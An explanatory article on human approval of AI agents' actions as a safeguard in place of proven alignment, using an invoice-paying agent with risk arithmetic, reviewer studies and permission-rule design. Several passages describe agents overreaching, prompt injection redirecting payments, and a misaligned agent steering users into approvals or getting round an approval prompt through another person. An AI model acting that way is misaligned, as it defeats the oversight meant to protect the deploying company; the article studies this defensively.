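# Human approval of AI actions as a substitute for reliable alignment

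## What it means to rely on human approval

Human approval of AI actions is a safeguard for software that acts on a person's behalf. The AI system proposes an action and carries it out only if a person accepts it. Engineers and policymakers often call this keeping a "human in the loop", though people also use that phrase for looser kinds of supervision. The safeguard attracts interest because developers cannot yet show that their systems will always act as intended, but companies want to use them anyway. If a person checks every important action, perhaps the system need not be fully trustworthy.

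The systems in question are AI agents, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines as software systems that include one or more AI models, operate within an environment and take actions there. Unlike a chatbot that drafts a letter for its user to send or throw away, an agent can send the letter itself.

A company might give an agent access to its accounts inbox. The agent reads suppliers' invoices, matches each one with a purchase order, looks up the supplier's bank details and prepares a payment. Alignment means that the agent acts as its users and developers intend, which here means paying suppliers what the company owes them and doing nothing else with the money. The alignment bar is how reliably the agent must do this before the company may deploy it for a given use, and it is higher for making payments than for sorting the inbox. Under per-action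 approval, the agent stops before each payment and sends a permission prompt to a reviewer, in this case an accounts clerk, who sees the supplier, amount and account number and accepts or refuses. Each payment is a consequential action because it spends money the company may never get back.

### The argument for a lower bar

A wrong payment leaves the company's account only if the agent proposes it and the clerk approves it. The rate of harm is therefore the rate of wrong proposals multiplied by the share of them that the clerk misses. If one in a hundred proposed payments is wrong and the clerk refuses nine in ten of those, one proposal in a thousand results in a wrong payment. A company that can accept that rate could deploy this agent with the clerk. Without the clerk, it would need an agent that proposes only one wrong payment in a thousand.

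The alternative to human approval is to establish the agent's reliability in advance, which is hard. OpenAI's December 2023 white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, gives two reasons. Agents often have to get many steps right in a row, so rare errors compound, and the real world contains many rare events that no tester foresees. OpenAI reasoned that while such evaluation remains immature, deployers and users may need to rely more on other practices, such as human approval of high-stakes actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, accept this premise, though they are much more doubtful about human oversight. Developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list beforehand everything an agent might do, and someone has to judge its actions while it runs.

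Approval also works when the approver does not know why the agent made an error. A clerk can refuse a payment after noticing only that it is going to the wrong account. The clerk does not have to be better at accounts than the agent, as long as the two mostly make mistakes on different payments.

Some early figures fit the argument. Operator, an agent OpenAI released in January 2025, used a web browser as a person would and asked for confirmation before critical steps. According to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI reported that Operator made errors on 13% of standard tasks and serious errors, such as emailing the wrong person, on 5%, and that confirmations cut both rates by 90%. That would reduce serious errors to 0.5% of tasks. The reduction carries over to daily use only if people reject bad proposals as often as the figure implies, even when they are busy.

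OpenAI's white paper acknowledges two weaknesses of human approval. The user may lack the context to understand what an action implies, and a user with many decisions to approve must make each one quickly. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn revenue on its own with one that can do so only after a user's approval. They argue that the two agents carry similar risks if the approval is a simple formality.

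### Approval, veto, monitoring and audit

Several other arrangements are also called human oversight. They are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the person does nothing.

Under approval, the payment does not go out unless the clerk agrees, so if the clerk is ill, suppliers wait for their money. Under a veto with a time limit, the agent announces the payment and makes it after, say, an hour unless the clerk objects, so the clerk's absence has the same effect as consent. Monitoring means that someone watches the agent work and can interrupt it. OpenAI's *o3 CUA System Card*, which covers a later model for Operator, describes a "Watch Mode" that requires the user to watch the agent on certain high-risk sites, such as email. In an audit, the clerk reads the log on Friday, after the payment has gone out, and may recover some of the money and correct the agent's instructions.

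Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* similarly distinguishes a human in the loop, who tells the system what to do, from a human on the loop, who oversees it and may override it. As with approval, harm under a veto requires two failures, but the second can now happen because nobody is watching. A monitor has to notice and react faster than the agent acts. According to the University of York's guidance on human control of AI, people can override a system only where they have the time, knowledge and skills to do so. Approval guarantees the time, at least in principle, because the action waits.

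OpenAI's white paper also suggests that agents "time out" periodically until a person reauthorises them. This resembles approval, except that the person agrees to let the agent keep running and does not approve any particular payment.

### From undersea robots to coding agents

The idea of having a human approve a machine's actions is older than AI agents. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) distinguished approval from veto in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their ten-level scale of automation runs from full human control to a computer that decides everything. At the fifth level, the computer carries out its chosen action if the human approves, and at the sixth it does so unless the human stops it in time.

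Feng and colleagues' scale for AI agents has five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver deals with the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve alone, such as a consequential action that needs a signature. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts these levels and traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank.

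Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. This supports the case for approval, since a deployer can add the safeguard without changing the model. But they recommend the approver level for work with many low-stakes decisions. For high-stakes expert work they prefer the operator level, where the user does the planning and the agent carries out its own suggestions only after the user approves them. Both levels involve approval, but only the operator has planned the work and so knows what should come next when judging a proposal.

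The best-known objection to giving people this kind of job comes from the study of industrial automation. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) discussed process plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Vigilance experiments had found that when little happens on a display, even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on it for more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators who seldom control the process also lose their skill at it and lose track of its current state, which they would need to know to step in. They are also asked to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do. The National Research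 Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating more and more jobs with very high responsibility and "very little to do".

Only part of this applies to per-action approval. The clerk has to answer each prompt before the payment can go through, which is more active than watching a display on which little happens. Bainbridge also thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure, and a clerk usually has more time to check an invoice than an operator has to deal with a failing reactor. The loss of skill is harder to avoid. A clerk who entered every payment by hand knew which suppliers had recently changed banks, but may not know this after two years of accepting proposals. If 99 proposals in 100 are correct, answering prompts also starts to resemble watching the display.

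Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and conclude that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. They describe the evidence on agents as still emerging, and much of what they cite concerns AI use in general. They add that users of an agent, unlike Bainbridge's operators, must supervise it while using it to do their own work.

In its Operator agent, OpenAI combined user approval with refusals and active monitoring. OpenAI trained the later model to refuse banking transactions and other high-risk tasks outright, so it apparently did not consider confirmation enough for the kind of action that the invoice agent performs. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asks by default before it runs commands or modifies files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts and that constant clicking leads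 to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention. The 93% alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the proposals may have been fine. Anthropic built an "auto mode" in which an automated check takes over most approvals, but warns that it is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

### Why an agent proposes a dangerous action

Anthropic's engineers list four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeager help, an honest mistake, instructions planted by an outsider, and a goal of the agent's own. They note that the defence in every case is to block the action. But a reviewer first has to recognise the action as dangerous, and the cause affects how likely that is.

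An overeager agent overreaches, pursuing the user's goal further than the user would allow. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. An invoice agent might respond to "clear the backlog" by paying bills that the company is disputing. Approval probably suits this cause best, because the person who gave the instruction knows what they authorised. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, Anthropic's automated check identified the danger correctly but misjudged whether the user's words covered the action. A human reviewer has an advantage in judging this, though a smaller one if a clerk is approving work that a manager requested. Overreach also tends to look like reasonable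 problem-solving, so a reviewer can easily approve it without checking closely.

When an agent makes an honest mistake, it has the facts wrong. For example, a user told one of Anthropic's agents to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name, which could have belonged to a colleague. A reviewer can catch such a mistake only if they know the fact the agent got wrong. If an agent confuses two suppliers with similar names and the approval prompt shows a plausible name and amount, the clerk reviewing the request has no reason to refuse.

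In prompt injection, planted instructions reach the agent through a file, a web page or the output of a tool. A fraudster might send an invoice with hidden text that directs the agent to a new bank account. The approval prompt shows the account number, so a clerk will catch the fraud by checking it against the company's own supplier records, but not by checking it against the forged invoice. Approval can still help considerably against such attacks when the action itself looks odd. OpenAI states in the o3 CUA card that explicit confirmation removes most of the risk that the model inadvertently gives away private data. But unlike honest mistakes, attacks can be adapted to whatever the reviewer checks.

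The last cause is misalignment in the strict sense, where the agent pursues a goal of its own. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it reported that it did not see this in practice, although it evaluates every model for it. Human approval protects least against this cause. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned agent could gradually bring a disengaged user to approve risky actions. The agent might also avoid the approval prompt altogether. In an example from OpenAI's white paper, an agent that is not allowed to take an action sends an email, which it is allowed to do, to persuade another person to take the action instead. When misalignment causes both the bad proposal and the failed review, a calculation that treats them as independent will underestimate the risk.

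Anthropic's list leaves out the user as a possible source of harm. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) lists harmful tasks as a risk area, alongside model mistakes and prompt injections. If the clerk is using the AI to steal from the company, requiring the clerk's approval does not protect the company.

### What a deployer has to answer

A deployer who wants to set a lower alignment bar because a person approves each consequential action needs answers to these questions, roughly in this order:

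1. How often does the agent propose something harmful, what share of those proposals must the reviewer refuse, and how much risk remains?
2. Which actions wait for approval, and who or what decides that an action is one of them?
3. Does the permission prompt show what the action will actually do?
4. How many requests can one person judge properly in a day, and at what pace?
5. When will the reviewer accept the machine's output in place of their own checking, the tendency that psychologists call automation bias?
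6. Would an extra step that makes the reviewer think first catch more harmful actions, and what would it cost in time and patience?
7. Could the AI mislead the person who reviews it?
8. What share of deliberately planted dangerous actions does the reviewer refuse, and would an automated check do better?
9. What would reveal that people have begun to sign without judging?
10. Can the reviewer refuse without penalty, and does the arrangement meet the law?
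11. Do the answers so far justify deployment for this particular use?
12. How far does approval lower the alignment bar, and for which systems does it not lower the bar at all?

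## Calculating how much risk a reviewer removes

An accounts clerk who refuses nine wrong payments in ten lets one in ten through. The same arithmetic works for any agent and any reviewer. Suppose an agent proposes N consequential actions, a share p of them is harmful, and the reviewer has a catch rate of c. The number of harmful actions that take effect is then

N × p × (1 − c)

If an AI proposes N actions, each harmful with probability p, and a reviewer blocks a fraction c of the harmful ones, the expected number of harmful actions carried out is N × p × (1 − c). Without the reviewer, it would be N × p. With the reviewer, p can therefore be 1/(1 − c) times as high for the same amount of harm.

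Suppose an agent that pays invoices and answers suppliers' emails takes 10,000 consequential actions a month, and its owner tolerates one harmful action a month on average. (If harmful actions occur independently, about a quarter of months will still have two or more.) The table gives the highest share of the agent's proposals that can be harmful without exceeding that average.

| Catch rate of the reviewer | Factor 1/(1 − c) | Permitted share of harmful proposals |
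|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5% | 1.05 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 13.6% | 1.16 | 1 in 8,640 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 1 in 100 |

The two lowest catch rates come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands overall and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 34 people approved or denied each of 18 actions in an assistant's simulated day and blocked 59.6% of the overreach. The 90% rate matches the one OpenAI reported for Operator's confirmations, and 99% is the rate the owner would need if the agent erred once in a hundred actions.

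The factor depends on the share of harmful actions the reviewer misses, and halving that share doubles the permitted p. Raising the catch rate from 5% to 60% relaxes the requirement on the agent by less than 2.5 times, while raising it from 90% to 99% relaxes it tenfold. The factor also shrinks if some harmful actions never reach the reviewer. A clerk who sees only 80% of the harmful actions and catches 90% of those has an effective catch rate of 72%, which lowers the factor from 10 to 3.6.

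An owner who already knows p can use the formula to work out how good the clerk must be. If one proposal in 500 is harmful, the agent makes 20 harmful proposals a month and the clerk has to catch 19 of them, or 95%. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar break-even figure in a procedure for deciding whether a company can deploy an agent. The evaluator either measures how often human review succeeds or states an assumption about it, in which case the agent qualifies only if the assumption holds. The procedure also requires the lower confidence bound, not just the average, to reach the target. This matters for small tests: a clerk who refuses 18 of 20 planted errors scores 90%, but the 95% lower bound is about 72%, which supports claiming only a 3.5-fold reduction in risk.

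### False refusals and the clerk's time

Reviewers also refuse actions that are harmless and wanted. Yan's participants refused about 6% of the actions that the task required. Nearly all of the invoice agent's 10,000 actions are harmless, so at this rate the clerk would block about 590 legitimate payments and emails a month. With a catch rate of 60% and the permitted 2.5 harmful proposals, the clerk would stop 1.5 harmful actions in the same month, with almost 400 false refusals for each one stopped.

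Yan's participants spent 142 seconds on their 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. At that pace, reviewing the invoice agent's actions would take 22 hours a month. More careful review takes longer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) had 80 volunteers each judge 12 proposals on one of four approval screens. The median decision took 16 seconds with a plain prompt and 39 seconds with a full log of the agent's earlier steps. Reviewing 10,000 actions would therefore take roughly 45 to 107 hours.

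Suppose the clerk costs 40 dollars an hour and each false refusal takes five minutes to correct. At the speed and error rates of Yan's participants, review would cost about 2,800 dollars a month, or 1,900 dollars for each harmful action stopped. Review loses money if the average harmful action costs the company less than 1,900 dollars.

### Sensitivity and willingness to refuse

A reviewer can raise the catch rate by getting better at telling harmful proposals from good ones, or by refusing more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, measures the two separately. Every proposal looks suspicious to some degree, and the reviewer refuses any that look more suspicious than some threshold. Harmful proposals look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, because a fraudulent invoice may look routine and a genuine one odd.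 Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the reviewer can tell the groups apart, as the distance between their averages in standard deviations. The reviewer's willingness to refuse depends on where they set the threshold.

If suspicion follows a normal curve of equal width in both groups, then d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate), where z(x) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share x of the area below it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two people trying to recognise faces. One is right about 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones, averaging 74% correct. Both have a d′ of 2, so their memories are equally good, but the second person says yes more readily.

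Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who oversee AI. They argue that effective oversight depends on detecting errors reliably, and that researchers should study separately what affects sensitivity and what affects the tendency to report an error. They count unfair outputs as errors, and point out that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Judging whether an action is harmful also requires a standard. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three different reviewers and rate 125 actions by coding agents. The cautious reviewer rated 64% of the actions risky, and the pragmatic one 30%. A company therefore has to decide what counts as harmful before it can estimate p or c.

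In Hossain and colleagues' study, the best screen repeated the user's original restriction and stated what the action would do in combination with earlier steps. The catch rate was 75.8% with this screen and 45.0% with the plain prompt, but false refusals were also higher, at 14.2% against 8.3%. Sensitivity was about 1.8 with the best screen and 1.3 with the plain prompt. If reviewers using the best screen had made false refusals only as often as those using the plain prompt, they would have caught about 65%. So roughly two-thirds of the improvement in the catch rate came from better discrimination and the rest from greater willingness to refuse. These estimates are rough because only 20 people used each screen.

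Reviewers with that sensitivity could catch 90% of harmful proposals just by being more suspicious, but they would also refuse 31% of harmless ones. To catch 99%, they would have to refuse 71% of harmless proposals. A reviewer who catches 99% of harmful proposals while refusing only 1% of harmless ones needs a d′ of about 4.7.

### Why an approval rate does not reveal the catch rate

Companies can easily count how often people approve AI actions, but the approval rate doesn't determine how many harmful actions those people catch. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code now approve 97% of permission prompts. Suppose the invoice clerk also approves 97% of the month's 10,000 proposals, 10 of which are harmful. The 300 proposals the clerk refuses could include all 10 harmful ones, for a catch rate of 100%, or none of them, for a catch rate of zero.

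An approval rate is informative only if the owner also knows p, the share of proposals that are harmful. Even then, it may give only an upper limit on the share of harmful proposals the reviewer caught. If 10% of proposals were harmful and a clerk refused 3% of all proposals, the clerk could have caught at most 30% of the harmful ones. If harmful proposals are rarer than refusals, the clerk could have caught all of them, so the approval rate sets no limit below 100%.

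Overall accuracy is no better a measure, because a clerk who accepts all 10,000 proposals is right 99.9% of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that review other models' recommendations, notes that accuracy can change because the reviewer gets better at telling good recommendations from bad ones or because it becomes more suspicious. A test that contains only harmful items has the opposite flaw, because a clerk who refuses everything gets full marks. To estimate sensitivity, the owner needs both the catch rate and the rate of false refusals.

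### When the agent improves or the workload grows

The formula treats c as a fixed property of the reviewer, but the best threshold depends on how common harm is. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) calculates this threshold from the reviewer's sensitivity, the frequency of harmful cases and the costs of missed harms and false refusals. Suppose a missed harm costs 2,000 dollars, a false refusal costs 5 dollars and the clerk's d′ is 1.8. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, the cheapest threshold gives a catch rate of about 64%. If the agent improves to one in 10,000, the cheapest threshold catches only about 18%, because there are now ten times as many harmless proposals for each harmful one, and the clerk might refuse any of them by mistake. The harm that gets through therefore falls only about fourfold, not tenfold, even though the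 clerk is no more tired or careless than before.

Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk where violations are rare, but half of the proposals in their study were harmful. The catch rates of 60% and 76% therefore probably overstate how well a real clerk would do with only a few harmful proposals a month.

Workload changes c as well. Turan simulated a reviewer who judges perfectly up to a certain number of requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request until only 20% is left. With a capacity of 25 requests, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending 64% of actions let 42% through, even though some dangerous actions then ran without review. Turan assumed this decline, and nobody has fitted it to real reviewers. Still, it shows how much an owner could overestimate c by testing a clerk only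 on the first few requests of the day. The invoice agent makes about 500 proposals per working day. With Turan's settings, a clerk who starts fresh each morning would catch every dangerous proposal in the first 25 but only 27% over the whole day, which reduces the risk by a factor of 1.4.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats an agent's dependence on human approval as a claim that needs evidence, such as how long people take to approve actions and how often they reject them.

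### Mild and severe harms

Counting harmful actions treats a misdirected thank-you note and a payment to a fraudster as equal. If the clerk catches them at different rates, the average catch rate can mislead. Suppose nine in ten harmful proposals are duplicate payments that cost the company 100 dollars each, and the clerk catches 95% of them. The tenth is a 20,000-dollar payment to a fraudster, which the clerk catches only 40% of the time because the forged invoice looks right. The average catch rate is almost 90%, so review reduces the number of harmful actions by a factor of about 10. But it removes only 42% of the expected loss, which is a reduction by a factor of 1.7.

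Yan found little sign that reviewers look harder at the actions that matter most. Among the participants who approved every action themselves, 12 of 34 allowed the assistant to permanently delete an old work timesheet, and the same number allowed it to add 12 dollars of travel insurance. Only 7 allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling, while 30 allowed an unrequested call to the airport. Without that nearly harmless call, the average catch rate would have been higher, at about 68%. An owner should therefore estimate p and c separately for each kind of harm, multiply each by its cost and add up the results.

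### Adding a second reviewer

If two clerks each catch 90% of harmful payments and their misses are independent, one harmful payment in a hundred gets past both, so adding the second clerk raises the risk reduction factor from 10 to 100. But if the second clerk misses half of the harmful payments the first missed, one in twenty gets through and the factor is 20.

Misses can coincide even if the clerks never talk to each other, because some proposals are harder to judge than others. Suppose that half of the harmful proposals are obvious and both clerks always catch them, while each clerk independently catches only 20% of the subtle half. Each clerk then catches 60% overall. If their misses were independent across all proposals, they would catch 84% together, but they actually catch 68%, which reduces the risk by a factor of 3.1 instead of the 6.3 the owner expected. Two people who look at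 the same screen and lack the same supplier records are likely to have this problem. The second clerk may also skip the check because the first has already signed.

Nuclear safety engineers have long had to allow for dependence between human errors. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, assess this dependence in a separate step before the analyst works out the probabilities of success and failure. The standard technique grades dependence in steps from zero to complete, as Herberger and Boring of Idaho National Laboratory describe.

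The second reviewer can also be an automated check. In Anthropic's experiment, the check allowed 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands. People refused 13.6% of all the commands, so they would have refused about 16 of those 116 if their refusals had been independent of the check's. They actually refused 6, or 5%. Adding a human reviewer after this check would therefore have raised the permitted p by a factor of about 1.05, rather than the 1.16 expected under independence.

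Bell and Swain leave sabotage out of their procedure and assume that staff act in what they believe to be the plant's interest. The formula for approval has a similar limit, because a catch rate measured on ordinary errors does not apply to a fraudster or to an AI that seeks approval for its own ends.

### A single irreversible catastrophe

An average of one harmful action a month is a useful measure for late payments and clumsy emails, because the company survives each one and can learn from it. Suppose, however, that one action in a million would ruin the company, for instance by sending its whole customer database to a stranger. The invoice agent takes 120,000 actions a year, so without review the chance of ruin is about 11% a year. A clerk who catches 90% of these actions reduces it to 1.2% a year, or almost 6% over five years. The clerk does cut the risk by a factor of 10, but the owner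 still has to decide whether the remaining chance is acceptable, since the company couldn't make up for ruin in later months.

Chatrath and colleagues allow for this with an optional second limit alongside average reliability. The company can cap the probability of a specified severe event or the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Either cap may rule out an agent that meets its target for average reliability.

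Setting such a limit requires an estimate of p for the catastrophic action, and ordinary operation provides almost no data for one. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one proposed action in a million is catastrophic, the owner would need about three million proposals with no catastrophic ones among them, which the invoice agent would take 25 years to produce.

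## Choosing which actions wait for approval

If the invoice agent sends every action for approval, the clerk spends most of the day on actions that could do little harm. If it sends too few, harmful actions take effect without the clerk having a chance to refuse them. Before the agent starts work, the deployer has to decide which actions it may take without approval, which need approval and which it may never take.

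### Sorting actions by what they could do

The deployer starts by listing everything the agent could do with the access it has, which may be more than its job requires. A login that lets an agent read an inbox, for example, may also let it delete messages. For each action, the deployer then asks whether the company could undo it, whom it would affect and how much it could cost. Part of the list for the invoice agent might look like this:

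| Action | Can the company undo it? | Who is affected? | Possible cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice with a purchase order | Yes | The company | A few minutes' work | Allow |
| Pay a small, matched invoice to an account used before | Sometimes | The company and a supplier | Up to a fixed limit | Allow, with a daily cap |
| Pay into a new or changed account | Rarely | The company and a supplier | The whole invoice | Ask |
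| Email a supplier about a disputed bill | No | A supplier | A damaged relationship | Ask |
| Permanently delete payment records | No | The company and its auditors | High | Forbid |
| Send the supplier database outside the company | No | Every supplier | Possibly ruinous | Forbid |

The name of an action is a poor guide to its risk. In Yan's simulated day, the assistant moved a promotional email to the trash and permanently deleted an old timesheet. Both are deletions, but the user can reverse only the first. Anthropic points out that sending code to a repository can be routine or a serious leak, depending on whether outsiders can read that repository. Approval rules therefore need to cover details such as the recipient, the amount and the destination.

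AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, offers a baseline in its guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. An agent may read data without approval, low-risk changes need one person's approval, and financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. AWS also recommends considering circumstances such as the time of day and how often the agent is making similar requests. For example, a payment that would normally go through could be held for approval if it is the fiftieth in a minute.

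Under this baseline, a person would approve even the smallest payment, which may cost more than it saves. Suppose 6,000 of the invoice agent's monthly payments are for less than 200 dollars and go to accounts the company has paid before, and one in 1,000 is wrong. Without review, the company would lose at most 1,200 dollars a month to these errors. Reviewers who performed like the participants in Yan's study who reviewed every action would save at most 720 dollars of that. If their time costs 40 dollars an hour and each false refusal takes five minutes to correct, the review would cost about 1,730 dollars. The company could reasonably let these payments go through without review and have the clerk check the others. It would still need a daily cap for each supplier, because a fraudster could split one large payment into many small ones.

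Yan's prototype permission system applies the strictest rule when an action matches several, and asks the user when it matches none. A deployer can reasonably forbid actions that the job never requires, often by removing the agent's access.

### Every step, the whole plan or only the exceptions

Approving every step gives the reviewer a chance to stop any harmful action, but leaves little time to review each one. Approving a plan instead lets the reviewer change course easily, because the agent has not yet done any work. Seeing the steps together can also help the reviewer notice harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps. Approving only exceptions takes the least time, but any harmful action that the rules treat as routine gets no review.

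People seem more willing to reject plans than individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests. This suggests that the low rejection rate for requests is not due to a general reluctance to refuse the agent.

The figures do not show that people examine plans more carefully or catch more harm in them. A plan contains many steps, and users may reject it because they object to just one. If users objected independently to 3% of steps, they would reject 39% of 16-step plans without examining them any more carefully. They may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another way of writing the program. If they have already rejected the plans they disliked, the permission requests that follow should contain less to refuse. Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were harmful, so neither reported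 percentage measures how often users catch harm.

Approving a plan also doesn't ensure that the agent will carry it out correctly. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks each. The most frequent error was that the agent's activity list didn't match what the agent did. In one case the list recorded a click on July 4, but the screenshot showed that the agent had selected July 9.

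The agent also lacks some facts when it writes its plan. The plan "Pay this week's invoices" does not include the account number on an invoice the agent has not opened. The clerk's approval of the plan can settle which suppliers to pay, but a payment to an unfamiliar account still needs its own approval.

### How often to check a long task

Zhou and colleagues, who presented their work at the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, also developed a model for deciding when an agent should pause during a task. They noticed that people generally checked the latest result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps to find the first mistake. People then told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid the work from there.

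The model looks for the schedule of checks that minimises the expected time this takes. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is then

T(i, j) = C + P × V(j) + Σ Q(m) × [D(m) + F(m) + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)]

C is the time the check takes, and P is the probability that every step from i + 1 to j is correct. V(k) is the shortest expected time to finish from step k. The sum covers each step m where the first error could have occurred, and Q(m) is the probability that it occurred there. D(m) is the time to find that error, F(m) is the time to explain the correction, and R(m, j) is the time the agent needs to redo steps m to j. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check, and picks the best next check for each starting point.

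Checking more often takes more time when nothing is wrong but leaves less work to search and redo when something is. In one example, an agent has five steps with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and each check, search and redone step takes one unit of time. Once the user has confirmed the first step, the best schedule has checks after the second, third and fifth steps, so the less reliable steps get more checks.

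Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents doing online shopping, editing images and playing a cooking game. Each person tried both the model's schedule and a single check at the end. The model's schedule cut the average task time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%. It saved about 29% of the time when the error came early but made tasks slightly slower when the error came late. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the model's schedule.

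This is good evidence for pausing during long tasks, but the model accounts only for time. Under the model, the clerk should check almost every step of a 16-step task if the agent gets at most 70% of steps right, but only check once, at the end, if it gets 99% right. About 15% of tasks at 99% accuracy would contain an error by then, and the clerk would see a payment made at step 10 only after the money had gone. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that future work explore mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

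The model also assumes that a check always reveals any existing error. In the earlier study, the eight participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. A deployer could use the model to schedule reviews of drafts and other work that the agent can redo, and separately require approval for each consequential action.

### What happens when users write the rules

Someone has to decide which actions need approval. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems for letting users set an agent's permissions, compared them with five commercial agents, and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. Giving users more control would seem to help, since they know best what they want the agent to do.

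Yan tested this idea in August 2026 with 113 American adults who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were needed for what the user had asked and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

Yan compared three designs. In the first, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, a language model had sorted the actions in advance into 8 that were allowed and 10 that went to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach. In the third, participants set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five necessary actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside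 these categories and ran automatically.

| | Approve every action | Model screens actions | Users write rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

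People who wrote rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They also blocked about 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts, but Yan found no reliable saving in total time.

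The 35 participants wrote 140 rules. Most of these (114) were "ask" rules, which left the decision for later, while 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Participants faced 245 attempts at overreach in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31, their "allow" rules let 15 run, and they were asked to decide on the other 199. They personally approved 133 of those, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that ran. Even if they had written no "allow" rules and had refused all 15 actions those rules let through, they would have blocked only 46% of the attempts.

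Every attempt to access private information during the day was overreach, so a "never" rule would not have blocked any legitimate access, but 23 of these 35 participants chose "ask". They could not know this when they wrote the rule, and keeping the choice open may have seemed prudent. Before the task, Yan had also asked participants about similar actions. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" later received a prompt, and they approved the action in 24 of them.

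Yan did not ask the people who wrote rules why they approved so much more. They may have assumed that anything reaching them had already passed a check. The prompts they saw also depended on their rules, so the approval rates in the table do not compare the same kinds of people. The difference in blocked overreach avoids this problem because it includes everyone and all seven actions.

The result is provisional. The groups were small, the day was a scripted simulation that took about 11 minutes, and no real money or data was at risk. Yan is the study's only author, and nobody appears to have repeated it. Yan also extended recruitment for the rule-writing group alone, so random assignment did not cover everyone in it. The difference was 25 points among people recruited before the extension, which suggests that the extension did not create the result, but only 16 of those people wrote rules.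 The three designs differed in several ways at once, so the study cannot show that writing rules makes people less careful.

The seven actions were also mostly mild. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task did not call for it, even if the participant was happy with it, and some participants may have wanted the lounge pass.

Programmers who use Claude Code often do the opposite and allow too much. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. It also reports that 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which has much the same effect. These users may have written their rules to stop the approval prompts, while Yan's participants wrote theirs before seeing any. Both sets of rules left few dangerous actions that the system would stop by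 itself.

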